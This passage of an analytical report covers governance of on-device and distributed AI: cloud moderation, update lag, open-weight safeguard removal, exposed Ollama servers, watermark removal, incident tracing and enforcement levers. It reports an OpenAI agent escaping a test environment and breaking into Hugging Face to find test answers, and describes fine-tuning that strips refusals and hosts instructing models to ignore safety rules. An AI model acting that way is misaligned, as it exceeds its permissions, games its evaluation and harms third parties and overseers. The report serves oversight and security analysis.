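Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content* also reports that Paint produces no image if the fourth step fails, while Photos logs an error and delivers the image anyway. Microsoft's two pages support some of this account.

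| Li's finding | Microsoft's pages |
|---|---|
| Prompts for local images go to Microsoft for moderation | Stated |
| A server issues identifiers for each request | Not mentioned |
| The app hides an identifier in the pixels | Not mentioned |
| The app uploads the image to get a signed label | The label is mentioned, the upload isn't |

The upload doesn't contradict Microsoft's promise not to store images, since a server can sign an image and then delete it. Microsoft collects user identifiers with prompts, so it could in principle connect a picture to an account. Li had no access to Microsoft's databases and did not establish that the company keeps the records needed to do so.

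All of this control depends on the app being the only way to use the model, but the model files are on the user's disk. Tom's Hardware reports that three of the four files Li found were encrypted, but Li could still examine all of them. Someone who wants forbidden pictures doesn't need to examine these files, because they can download an open image model instead. Microsoft's moderation is still useful against people who use Paint because it came with their PC.

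### Do six vendors really work this way?

*Models on Device, Governance in the Cloud* claims that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Apple, Meta and Adobe let computation move to the device but keep moderation, identifiers and signing in the cloud.

The analysis's own table undermines the claim. It lists image generation at OpenAI, Google and Adobe as running in the cloud, so there is no local model to control in those three cases. Meta's entry is "product-dependent", and the evidence concerns a service for checking watermarks.

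Apple lists its photo editing tools Clean Up, Extend and Spatial Reframing, along with its image generator Image Playground, among the features that rely on server-side models. This contradicts Apple's entry, which puts photo editing on "local hardware". In announcing the new features, Apple (2026) says that Image Playground's model runs on Private Cloud Compute, its isolated cloud system, and that generated and edited images carry a hidden watermark. The watermark therefore isn't evidence of a server controlling a local model.

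So the evidence clearly fits only Microsoft among the six vendors. For text, Apple and Google come closer to doing the opposite, since they supply safety checks with the local model. The analysis found no vendor giving up cloud governance for on-device models. That may be loosely true, since each keeps some rules and accounts on its servers, but an overseer shouldn't assume from this that a server checks a given local model's prompts.

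A tester can check whether a feature depends on a server by disconnecting the device and trying the feature. If it stops working, a server may be controlling it and may also be running the model. If it keeps working, no server is checking requests before the answers appear. The app could still upload a log later, so the tester should also monitor what it sends after reconnecting.

The analysis gives sensible reasons for a vendor to prefer filtering on a server. Filters need frequent changes as people find new ways around them, and a vendor can change a filter on a server in minutes, while one on the device has to wait for an update. A server can also count repeated attempts to get around the filter.

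### How long an update takes

Suppose a developer discovers that its on-device model gives dangerous answers and releases a corrected version. Each day, a tenth of the devices that still have the old model install the new one. After $t$ days, the share still running the old model is

$$0.9^t,\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9^{30}\approx 0.042.$$

Half the devices update within a week, but about 4% still have the dangerous model after a month. With ten million devices, that is about 420,000. The share falls to 1% after 44 days.

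Real devices don't all update at the same rate, and this makes the tail much longer. Suppose half of them update at 18% a day and the other half, mostly old phones and neglected PCs, at 2%. A tenth of all devices still update on the first day. After 30 days, however, the share left is

$$\tfrac12(0.82^{30})+\tfrac12(0.98^{30})\approx 0.27.$$

After a week, 56% of devices still have the old model, not far above the 48% in the simpler case. A developer that extrapolated from the first few days would expect to be nearly finished after a month, but more than a quarter of its devices would still have the old model.

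These shares also cover only devices that connect. If 5% of all devices never connect, and the rest follow the simpler pattern, the developer's records show 4% still running the old model while the true figure is about 9%. Someone who wants to keep the old model can join that group by turning off updates.

The developer could make each version expire unless the device renews it, say every 30 days. This would limit how long old versions stay in use, but it would cut off a clinic with no internet access. A determined owner may also be able to alter the software that enforces the expiry. When every request needs a server, as in Paint, the server can refuse old versions of the app immediately.

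App makers can respond to faults in models they don't control. Different Android devices run different versions of Gemini Nano, and Google lets an app check which version a device has. The app could then switch off a feature on devices with a version known to be faulty, without waiting for a system update.

### What remains when the user has the weights

The developer of an open-weight model cannot push updates to copies that people have already downloaded. The developer can publish a safer version, but old copies keep working and people can keep sharing them. Any protection must be in the weights at release or in a license that the downloader chooses to follow.

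Refusals are the usual protection, but further training easily removes them. Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *GRP-Obliteration* (2026) that further training on a single prompt raised the share of harmful requests that OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B complied with from 13% to 93%. The prompt concerned one kind of harm, but the model also became more willing to comply with requests involving many others. Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, but according to O'Brien, Casper and colleagues in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), existing methods had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile training, each a small adjustment of the weights.

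Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better than adding protections after training. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as the best existing protections added after training could withstand. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

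This result is much stronger than any available for refusals, but it covers a narrower problem. Filtering suits rare, specialized knowledge that ordinary users won't miss. Phishing, by contrast, mostly requires the ability to write a convincing email, which a model can't easily do without. The models in the study were also small, and a well-funded group could train for longer than the researchers did.

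The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone included it with the question, for example through a search tool. A developer that tests the model alone may therefore overestimate how much the filtering protects people once users connect the model to the web.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, so a developer has to assess beforehand what the model could do without its protections. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The trained model still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high risk. This kind of test is more informative than a refusal rate because it measures what the model can do if its refusals are removed.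 However, it can't account for better training methods or tools that appear after the release.

Meta's Llama license comes with a policy that forbids uses such as making illegal weapons, while many of Alibaba's Qwen models use a standard open-source license without such rules. These rules can restrain companies whose lawyers read the license, but not criminals, who will ignore it. A license also doesn't help the licensor identify violators, so any penalty depends on someone else discovering the violation.

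### Counting the servers people left open

Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, normally accepts requests only from the machine it is installed on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, where it may accept requests from anyone who finds it.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a joint survey with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, the scans recorded 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries, but 36% of those hosts appeared only once. A core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity.

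Other counts look very different.

| Count | Hosts | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys, whole survey | 175,108 | Every host seen at least once in 293 days |
| SentinelLABS and Censys, core | About 23,000 | Hosts that kept appearing |
| A security researcher, April 2026 | About 25,000 | Hosts found open at around that time |
| Cisco Talos, September 2025 | 1,139 | Hosts that one earlier search identified |

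The last two figures come from *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU*, which presents them as a 22-fold increase in seven months. An increase that large is doubtful. The SentinelLABS survey averaged about 24,700 sightings a day. If it recorded each open host about once a day, then roughly 25,000 were reachable on a typical day well before April 2026, and most of the apparent growth comes from differences in search method.

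The 25,000 figure is more useful for estimating how much computing power strangers can use at a given moment. The total of 175,108 is a better indication of how many people have made the mistake, but even that is uncertain because scans usually tell hosts apart by network address. A scan could count a home PC many times if its address changes every week, or count several machines behind one address as a single host.

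The survey also leaves out servers that run programs other than Ollama and all models that aren't open to the internet, which are presumably the great majority of local models. A scan can't show whether strangers are using an open server, for example to write spam, or whether it is sitting idle.

SentinelLABS found that over 48% of the hosts advertised the ability to call tools, so a stranger's request might trigger actions as well as text. A smaller group of 5,000 hosts combined high capability with an average uptime of 87%, which makes them dependable enough for an attacker to build on while the owner pays for the electricity.

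At least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, had standing instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules. The true number may be higher because the scans could read only instructions that a host revealed. A host whose model doesn't refuse requests wouldn't need such instructions, so the count would miss it.

The models varied much less than their owners did. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common families by every count SentinelLABS used, and 72% of the compression formats it observed used 4 bits per weight. Compression can change which requests a model refuses, so a developer should test the popular 4-bit version before release as well as the 16-bit one.

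SentinelLABS concludes that responsibility is spread across thousands of owners, who depend on a few developers for their models. Those developers can influence the next release but not the copies already in use. Owners are also hard to reach. About a third of the hosts were in the largest cloud companies' data centers, where the provider can contact a customer or shut down a machine. Another third were on telecom and home networks, where SentinelLABS notes that such powers often don't exist. The survey could not classify 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method.

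The makers of local software may have the best opportunity to protect people who expose a model to the internet by mistake. They could require a password for any connection from the internet, which would still let anyone run a model at home. Existing installations would get this change only when their owners updated the software, and owners who have forgotten about a server are likely to update slowly.

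### Sokhansanj's proposals

*Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) also starts from the premise that technical safeguards fail when users control the code, and that regulators can't see what runs on a personal computer. It proposes three technical measures and three policy measures. The table shows how well they would work on an organization that wants to follow the rules, the careless owner of an open server, and someone who intends harm.

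| Proposal | Willing organization | Careless owner | Determined misuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking where content came from | Can label its output | Helps if the software does it by default | Can use software that doesn't |
| Configurable safe environments | Can set a guard and limits for staff | Helps if the safe settings are the default | Can change the settings |
| Distributed open-source oversight | Gets warnings and fixes | Benefits only after updating | Can read about the flaws too |
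| Polycentric governance, with authority shared among many bodies | Gets rules suited to its field | A cloud company or school can step in | Can move to a machine at home |
| Community participation | Can help write the rules | May learn of the problem | Can ignore the rules |
| Liability safe harbors, or legal protection for those who take set precautions | Has a reason to take them | Has a reason only if aware of the risk | Has no use for them |

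None of the six would stop a capable person who already has the weights and wants to misuse them. They are still worth considering, because the exposed servers are a large problem that seems to result mostly from carelessness. Safe environments look the most promising, if the safe settings are on by default. A hospital could also lock those settings because it controls its employees' machines, but a person at home can undo whatever they configured.

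Open-source oversight helps only if someone acts on the warnings, and NEAR AI apparently didn't. With local models, a warning has to reach thousands of owners, who may not know that anyone is looking for problems. It would work better if the software checked for warnings and showed them to the owner.

A safe harbor needs conditions that an outsider can verify, and a condition like "reasonable guardrails" would be hard to judge. A maker of local software could more easily show that its program requires a password for outside connections and comes with a guard switched on, and that it offers a fix within a set number of days. The protection should depend on what the maker controls, since no maker can promise that owners will install the fix.

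Sokhansanj estimates that local models are only months behind the best proprietary ones. The gap is probably wider for the models people actually run, because the most common size on the exposed servers was 8 to 14 billion weights, and the best open models are far larger. If a dangerous ability appears first in a hosted model, people can use the delay before it reaches home PCs to prepare defenses that don't depend on controlling the model, such as patching vulnerable software.

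## Tracing an incident to a model, a machine and a person

When a harmful answer gets past all these controls, someone has to work out where it came from. Each party in a split system has only part of the evidence, so an investigator will learn more by asking five narrow questions than by asking who was responsible.

| Question | Evidence | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model produced the output? | Watermarks, fingerprint tests, a hash of the weights | Developer and host |
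| Which machines computed it? | Signed receipts, routing records, attestations | Gateway and hosts |
| Which operator ran them? | Hosting contracts, payments, network addresses | Cloud or internet company |
| Who asked? | Account, payment and login records | App or gateway |
| Who could have prevented the harm? | Alerts, settings, earlier warnings | Each party, about itself |

Identifying the model often doesn't help identify the machine, and identifying the machine often doesn't help identify the person. A test may show that the model is Llama 3, but thousands of machines run it. A network address may lead to a home broadband line, but only the internet provider knows whose line it is. The party whose machine produced the answer may also not be the one that could have prevented the harm. A host running the model's middle layers never received the text, whereas a gateway operator whose system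 retried a refused request with an unfiltered model could clearly have stopped at the refusal.

The person who sent the request is often harder to identify than the model or the machine. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* compares free plans from several providers. The most demanding sign-up was Mistral's, which requires a verified phone number but no payment card. OpenRouter allows 50 requests a day to free models without a deposit. An account record may therefore lead only to a throwaway email address.

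Many open servers don't have user accounts. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which required authentication. On the other 36,000 or so, the owner's log would identify a visitor only by network address, if at all.

### Signed receipts along the chain

A host can sign a receipt for each piece of work. If host $k$ receives the data $a_{k-1}$ and sends out $a_k$ at time $t_k$, its receipt is

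$$R_k=\mathrm{Sign}_k\big(\text{request number},\ \mathrm{Hash}(a_{k-1}),\ \mathrm{Hash}(a_k),\ \mathrm{Hash}(R_{k-1}),\ t_k\big).$$

Each receipt contains a hash of the one before, so nobody can remove or reorder receipts without breaking the chain. An investigator checks that the output hash in one receipt equals the input hash in the next. A careful host makes the same comparison before starting work and rejects data that doesn't match, because otherwise it may be blamed for the previous host's fault.

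Receipts are small enough to keep for years. Three hashes, a signature, a request number and a timestamp take less than 200 bytes, so four hosts produce under 1 KB per request, compared with about 164 MB of activations in the earlier Llama example. But an investigator still needs the activations to find which machine computed wrongly.

If one host refuses to sign, its neighbors' receipts still show what went in and what came out, as long as they sign for what they exchanged with it. If two adjacent hosts refuse, nobody can tell which of them caused a fault. A signature also identifies a key, not a machine, so a host can sign for work it secretly passed to someone else. Keeping the key inside isolated hardware prevents this if the attested program does the work itself.

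### Logs that reveal tampering

An operator who comes under suspicion may be tempted to edit old records. A tamper-evident log makes this detectable by combining each new entry $e_i$ with a hash of everything before it:

$$L_i=\mathrm{Hash}(L_{i-1},e_i).$$

The operator gives the latest value of $L$ to outsiders, say once a day. Changing an old entry changes every later value, including those that outsiders already have. Arranging the hashes as a tree also lets the operator prove that one entry is in the log without showing the others. For a million entries the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

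Such a log can still contain false entries and gaps, because the operator decides what to write. Signed receipts help users find gaps, because if a user has a receipt with no matching log entry, the operator left the entry out. The outsiders also need to compare the values they receive, or the operator could keep a separate log for each of them.

Some private inference services already keep public logs. Miller explains that these logs hold copies of attestations and code changes, so an auditor can check later what ran on a given day. The auditor could then identify which software version answered a request months ago, even if nobody kept the request.

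### Credentials and watermarks

Sometimes an investigator has only the text or image itself. The file may carry a content credential, a signed label containing a hash of the content and a statement of how it was made, such as "generated by this program on this date". Anyone can check the signature, and if someone changes the content, it no longer matches the hash. A screenshot doesn't carry the label, so an investigator can't infer where an image came from when the credential is missing.

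A watermark is part of the content and so goes wherever the content goes. A well-known method for text works while the software is choosing tokens. Before each choice, it uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, then raises the scores of the green tokens slightly. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. If $G$ of $n$ tokens are green, the test score is

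$$z=\frac{G-n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}.$$

An unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. If a text contains 140, then $z\approx5.7$, and the probability of an unmarked text having that many is below one in ten million.

Rewriting weakens the watermark. If only a quarter of those tokens kept it, the text would have about 110 green ones, a count that unmarked text reaches about 9% of the time. Restoring the original certainty would take 16 times as much text, or 3,200 tokens. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), people thoroughly paraphrased marked text, and detection then took 800 tokens on average at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. A long report might therefore remain traceable after rewriting, but a phishing email would be too short.

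Whoever chooses the tokens controls whether the text carries a watermark. In a classic Petals network, the user's client chooses them, so the user can leave the watermark out, as can anyone who runs open weights at home. Developers can train a model to produce the watermark by itself, but further training may remove it. Even an intact watermark normally identifies only the service, unless the service uses a different key for each customer.

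Image watermarks hide a signal in the pixels, like the identifier Li found in pictures from Paint. They can survive cropping and compression but not every attack. In 2023, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues added noise to marked images and had a generative model rebuild them (*Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*). This removed 93% to 99% of the marks made by RivaGAN, an otherwise robust method.

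### Fingerprints and agents' names

A model fingerprint is a pattern of behavior that distinguishes one model from others. Zhang and colleagues looked for such patterns in their identity test of resellers. A developer can also plant a fingerprint by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret question.

These tests need a live service and show only what it runs today, which may differ from what it ran on the day of the incident. An investigator who has only one suspicious paragraph and no watermark to look for can usually do little more than guess which model produced it.

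When an AI agent visits a website, the site's log normally records its user agent, a line of text that names the visiting program. Whoever runs the program can put any name there. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes six machines on Google's cloud that stole 53 decoy keys in six days and tried to use each one on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of taking it. Their user agent was GrokBot, so a site operator who trusted it would have blamed the wrong company.

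A signed identifier is more reliable. The agent's operator publishes a public key and signs every request with the matching private key, so a visitor without the private key can't pass for the operator's agent. This clears honest operators of attacks by other people, but attackers won't sign their requests.

| Tool | With open weights | After rewriting | With one uncooperative host |
|---|---|---|---|
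| Signed receipts | Work if the host signs | The text no longer matches its hash | Leave a gap |
| Tamper-evident log | Works if the host keeps one | The entry remains but is harder to find | The host can omit entries |
| Content credentials | The user can leave them out | Editing breaks the match | Fail if that host should sign |
| Text watermark | The user can leave it out | Sometimes detectable in long texts | Fails if that host chooses the tokens |
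| Image watermark | The user can leave it out | Survives many edits, but not all | Fails if that host makes the image |
| Model fingerprint | Fine-tuning can weaken it | Unaffected, since it tests the service | The host can answer with another model |
| Signed agent identifier | Works if the agent's operator signs | Unaffected | Works if the host doesn't have the key |

None of the tools in the table can trace text to someone who runs an open-weights model alone and rewrites the output. They are more useful for commercial chains, where most parties have a reputation to protect and want to prove that the fault was someone else's.

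### Two million planted secrets

An investigator can also test a chain without help from any host. Moore (2026) did this in *Three breaches, endless leaks* by planting decoy secrets in about two million AI prompts. Moore is chief research officer at Dragos, the industrial cybersecurity company that published the study on November 19.

Such decoys are called canary tokens. According to Thinkst's *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* (2025), a company leaves fake access keys among its files and receives an alert when an intruder uses one. Moore's team put access keys and unique web links in prompts. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the keys were real Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys for empty accounts that logged everything. Each secret appeared in only one request, so when somebody used it, Dragos could look up that request's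 prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

The team also mapped the route that requests took. Its requests included the address of an image on Dragos's own server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time of the fetch. The team also sent slightly broken requests. Each router put the error message from the machine behind it inside its own error message, so the final message showed the chain of machines. The team traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred of them included a system it could not identify.

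The prompts went out between July and November 2026. Moore's team found at least three hosting providers from which attackers were stealing data, and none of the three knew. The earliest theft was in mid-July. In the largest, attackers took a couple of hundred keys, all sent to the same provider during a few short periods in late October. They stole every request that Dragos sent in those periods, and used some of the keys within hours.

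In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention (ZDR) flag. Real customers' requests went through the same systems as the decoys, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied the customers' requests too, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026).

Data also leaked without a break-in. On a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest seller, some sellers had turned on logging and were collecting the traffic they handled. One router was sending some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers. McDaniel (2026) also reports in *Dragos Canary Study* that one seller inserted about 1,000 hidden tokens into every prompt. The app's own record of the prompt would not include those tokens, so it would not explain a strange answer that a customer complained about.

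A Chinese AI lab that Dragos did not name fetched the links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection". Prompts sent to US companies that host the lab's models had the same result.

### What a used secret can prove

A used key shows that somebody obtained the contents of that prompt, but not where along the route they got it. An investigator has to compare routes to narrow down the location. Suppose secrets leak when routers A and B each send requests to host X, but not when they send them to host Y. The leak is then probably at X, or at a hidden system that handles only X's traffic. A hidden system is a realistic possibility, because several hundred of the routes in the study included systems that Dragos couldn't identify.

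Some of the keys stolen in October came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived. KBY Technologies points out that this is an interpretation of the pattern, not a confirmed cause. Dragos also inferred that one attacker had breached two providers, because someone used secrets from both on a single rented server at almost the same time. That is good evidence that the same user had both sets of secrets, but two thieves could have sold their keys to the same buyer.

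Outsiders usually have to rely on the company to learn what caused a leak. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports the hosting company's November 21 disclosure that one of its AI coding agents had put an access credential in a public code repository. An intruder used the credential to download stored samples of customers' prompts, including five of the researchers' canaries (decoy prompts). The canaries could have shown that prompts had leaked, but not that a coding agent's mistake had caused it.

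A used link is weaker evidence than a used key, because security software opens links automatically. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, said on November 24 that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, logged them and visited some of them, including links from zero data retention (ZDR) requests. The company also said it had found no sign that prompts had otherwise leaked to third parties.

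People at or near the unnamed lab also appear to have seen a link. Twenty-four days after one prompt went out, somebody posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters, so The Hacker News reports that the poster must have been reading a stored copy of the full prompt. The evidence it describes seems to support the slightly weaker claim that someone had stored the full link, since a security log containing only links would have been enough.

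MiniMax has since deleted the recorded links from its security logs. The deletion protects customers, but if nobody made a sealed copy first, it also destroyed evidence that could have confirmed MiniMax's account.

A route without any alerts may not be safe either. If a thief copies a share $c$ of the traffic and tries a share $u$ of the stolen keys, the chance that $n$ decoys produce at least one alert is

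$$1-(1-cu)^n.$$

Two million prompts spread evenly over 2,000 routes would be 1,000 per route. A thief who copied 1% of a route's traffic and tried one in ten of the keys he found would then go undetected 37% of the time. A thief who read the prompts for business secrets and never used the keys or links would always go undetected.

OpenRouter removed three providers three days after Dragos published the study. It is also adapting the canary method for continued testing and checking network paths for undisclosed forwarding. It now asks for validation before it restores any endpoint's ZDR status. Without such checks, a gateway depends on what hosts report about themselves, which is its main weakness.

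Removal doesn't establish that a provider was at fault. Dragos and OpenRouter each referred to three providers without naming them, and KBY Technologies notes that neither said whether they were the same three. Miller writes that, besides Phala, the removed providers were "apparently" Atlas Cloud and GMI Cloud. Together AI, which admitted losing decoys, is not among them. Atlas Cloud resells MiniMax's models, and it told users of three of those models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed. A reseller like this may have been removed because of something that happened further along the chain.

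### Malware that needed no provider

In August 2025 the security company ESET found PromptLock on a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. PromptLock is ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. It used gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which ran locally through Ollama. OpenAI received no requests, so it had no account to suspend and no conversation to give investigators.

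The program contained much of what a provider's log would have shown. Its prompts were written into the code, so ESET could read the instructions to list files, pick out valuable ones and write scripts to copy and encrypt them. The code also showed which model the program used and how the program contacted it. But the model wrote new scripts on each run, so defenders could not rely on finding exact copies of earlier ones.

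None of this revealed the author. Researchers at New York University then came forward, which a criminal would have had no reason to do. They said that PromptLock was their prototype, so the case had no criminal and no known victims.

*The Illusion of Local Privacy* found that prompts can stay in memory after inference, so investigators should copy the memory of a running machine before anyone switches it off. If the model is on another computer, the victim's network records could contain that computer's address.

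A larger intrusion in July 2026 involved OpenAI's own model, but the victim, Hugging Face, again began investigating without OpenAI's logs. PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face* describes how an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face analyzed 17,000 logged events with GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, because safeguards on US models had blocked the work.

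The events showed what the intruder had done, but according to Secure Blink, Hugging Face did not know who or what was behind the attack when it disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI took responsibility five days later. OpenAI (2026) then said that outside advisers were helping to validate its understanding of what the models did on both companies' networks. Forlini (2026) contrasts the two companies' disclosures in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. If someone had run an open-weight agent at home instead, no company would have had matching records to come forward with.

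### Investigating one harmful answer

Suppose a health app tells a user to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. The app sends its requests through a gateway, which routed this one to a service with two hosts. Host A runs the first 40 blocks of Llama 3 70B, and host B runs the other 40. The retention periods below are assumptions, though 30 days is also the longest OpenAI keeps ordinary logs by default.

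| Record | Kept by | Kept for | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations passed between the hosts | Hosts A and B | 7 days | Nobody can tell which host computed wrongly |
| Prompt and answer as the model received and produced them | Host A | 30 days, or not at all under ZDR | Nobody can re-run the exact request |
| Request number, chosen hosts and any refusals | Gateway | 90 days | The hosts remain unknown |
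| Receipts and software versions | Hosts A and B | 1 year | The hosts' accounts rest on their word |
| Link between the user and the request number | App | Until the user closes the account | Nobody can connect the user's complaint to a particular request |
| The answer on the screen | User | Until the user deletes it | The app could deny having shown it |

The records that expire first belong to the hosts, but the investigator doesn't yet know who the hosts are. The order therefore has to be slightly different from the order of expiry:

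1. **Save the user's copy.** Export the conversation if possible, with the time, time zone and any receipt. A retyped version with one wrong character won't match a hash.
2. **Get the request number and the hosts' names on the same day.** The app can supply the number, and the gateway can look up the hosts. Ask both to stop deleting their own records and to pass the same instruction down the chain at once. If the user complains on day 9, the activations are already gone.
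3. **Secure the hosts' records.** Take the activations first, then the text, then the receipts and software versions. Ask each host to sign a hash of what it hands over, so that it can't produce a different version later.
4. **Compare the text at every boundary.** Check what the user typed, what the app added, what the gateway forwarded and what host A received. The first difference shows where the request changed. Then follow the answer back to the screen in the same way, since the app may have edited it.
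5. **Test the model.** Run the recorded prompt and answer through a trusted copy, with the same version and settings. If that copy would plausibly have chosen the same tokens, the hosts probably computed correctly and the fault is in the model or its instructions. If not, re-run each host's layers on the saved activations.
6. **Find out who had a chance to stop it.** Look for a guard model's alert, a refusal that the gateway bypassed, or an earlier complaint about the same advice. Check at the start whether a law sets a deadline for reporting the incident, because it may expire before the investigation ends.

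If the activations are missing, the investigator can still show that the service gave an answer the promised model would not have given, but can't tell whether host A or host B was to blame. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the user's copy and the app's record may be the only text left. The investigator can test the model on that text but can't rule out that the gateway or a hidden reseller changed it on the way.

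Losing the gateway's routing record does more damage, because the investigator then has to ask every host the gateway uses to search for a request by its time and approximate length. With 40 possible hosts, the investigator may not find the right one before the activations expire in seven days. If the app never recorded which user sent which request, the other companies can't supply that information, because their customer is the app and they don't know who the patient is.

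## Enforcing usage policies and assigning legal duties

Even when an investigator knows which model, host and person were involved in producing a harmful answer, someone still needs the right to act. That right comes from an agreement between the parties or from a law that gives one of them a duty.

### What a usage policy is in law

A usage policy lists things people may not do with a model. It has no legal force until a contract or a license refers to it.

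A contract binds only those who agreed to it. If a customer breaks a usage policy in the contract, the company can end the service or sue for its losses. A license is a rights holder's permission to do something the law would otherwise forbid, such as copying a protected work. Anyone who breaks its conditions can lose that permission, and the rights holder can then sue for infringement even if the two never made a contract.

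Enforcing an open-weight model's license depends largely on whether copyright covers the weights, which courts have not settled. Copyright protects human authorship, but training produces weights automatically. If copyright doesn't apply, the license works only as a contract, and someone who copied the file from a friend may never have agreed to it.

In a commercial chain, the developer's contract requires the host to impose the usage policy on gateways, which impose it on apps, which impose it on users. Each party can usually enforce the terms only against the next one. If a health app's user breaks the developer's rules, the developer can suspend the gateway or the app, but it may have no agreement with the user. If one contract is missing, the terms don't reach the parties further down the chain. For example, unofficial resellers that sell GPT-5 in regions where OpenAI doesn't offer it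 have little reason to pass on OpenAI's rules.

### Three sets of terms

| | Claude | Llama 3 | BLOOM on the public Petals network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rules are | Anthropic's usage policy, part of its terms of service | Meta's acceptable use policy, part of the Llama license | BLOOM's license; the Petals software adds no rules |
| How people accept them | By opening an account | By downloading or using the model | By using the model |
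| Who could enforce them | Anthropic | Meta | BLOOM's licensor |
| What the enforcer can do | Limit or close the account | End the license, demand deletion, sue | Sue |
| How it would learn of a violation | From its own monitoring | From someone else | From someone else |

Anthropic can close a violator's account itself, so it rarely needs a court. Meta can terminate a violator's license and demand that they delete the model, but to enforce that demand it has to find them and get a court order.

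BLOOM's license is worded more strictly than Llama's in one respect, because it requires anyone who distributes the model or offers remote access to it to put the use restrictions into an enforceable agreement with whoever receives or uses it. A volunteer who hosts BLOOM's layers for strangers is arguably offering remote access, yet a user can connect through Petals without any agreement with the server's owner. The license came from BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, so it isn't obvious who would sue to enforce it.

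### Points where someone can still act

Besides contracts and licenses, outsiders have some leverage to enforce rules through each thing a network needs: model weights, machines, a way for participants to find each other and sometimes payments.

| Point | Lever | Example | Way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model repository | Remove or restrict a model | Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model of an abusive web forum, in 2022 | Copies on other sites |
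| Gateway | Drop a host or a customer | OpenRouter dropped three providers in November 2026 | Another gateway |
| Payment service | Refuse payments | A card processor cut off Civitai, a site for sharing image models, in 2025 over explicit content | Cryptocurrency, or a network that charges nothing |
| Coordination service | Shut a directory, relay or website | No well-known case for AI inference | A new relay, or a modified copy of the software |
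| Cloud company | Close an account | Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit in 2025 | Another cloud, or private machines |
| Chip supplier | Withhold chips | Nvidia's reported demand for customer lists | Gaming cards and secondhand hardware |
| App store | Remove an app | Apple removed several "nudify" apps in 2024 | A website |

Newspapers reported that the unit used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft then reviewed its own business records, without reading the customer's content, and disabled some of the unit's cloud and AI services. The cloud company that runs a hospital's middle layers could likewise act on evidence from a journalist or a patient. But *The Guardian* reported that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon, and a customer can often move its data before a cloud company finishes an inquiry.

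Nvidia has leverage over its customers' customers. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that smaller cloud companies must tell Nvidia who their customers are and how much capacity each needs before Nvidia allocates any chips. The article relies on reporting by The Information, and Nvidia hasn't published the requirements. They would affect companies waiting for the newest chips but not a volunteer with a three-year-old gaming card.

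A closed model's developer has more control than anyone in the table. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the policy institute IAPS, describes a letter in which the US Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a license to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to foreign nationals anywhere. Anthropic shut off access to the models. IAPS considers it unclear whether the government's existing powers covered remote use, but the letter worked because it went to the one company that could comply. A similar letter to Meta about Llama 3 would have had no effect on copies people had already downloaded.

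Most of the means of enforcement work better against a business than against a hobbyist. A business needs dependable payments, fast chips and a place in the app store, and it loses customers if it loses any of them. A free volunteer network depends mainly on the repository and the coordination service. Whoever runs Mesh LLM's two relays, for instance, could refuse a machine, but this wouldn't affect a machine with a direct connection to the others.

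### Identity checks by compute providers

Several proposals would require companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are, much as banks must. The check would link a rented machine to a person or company, so that a ban or court order could be enforced against them.

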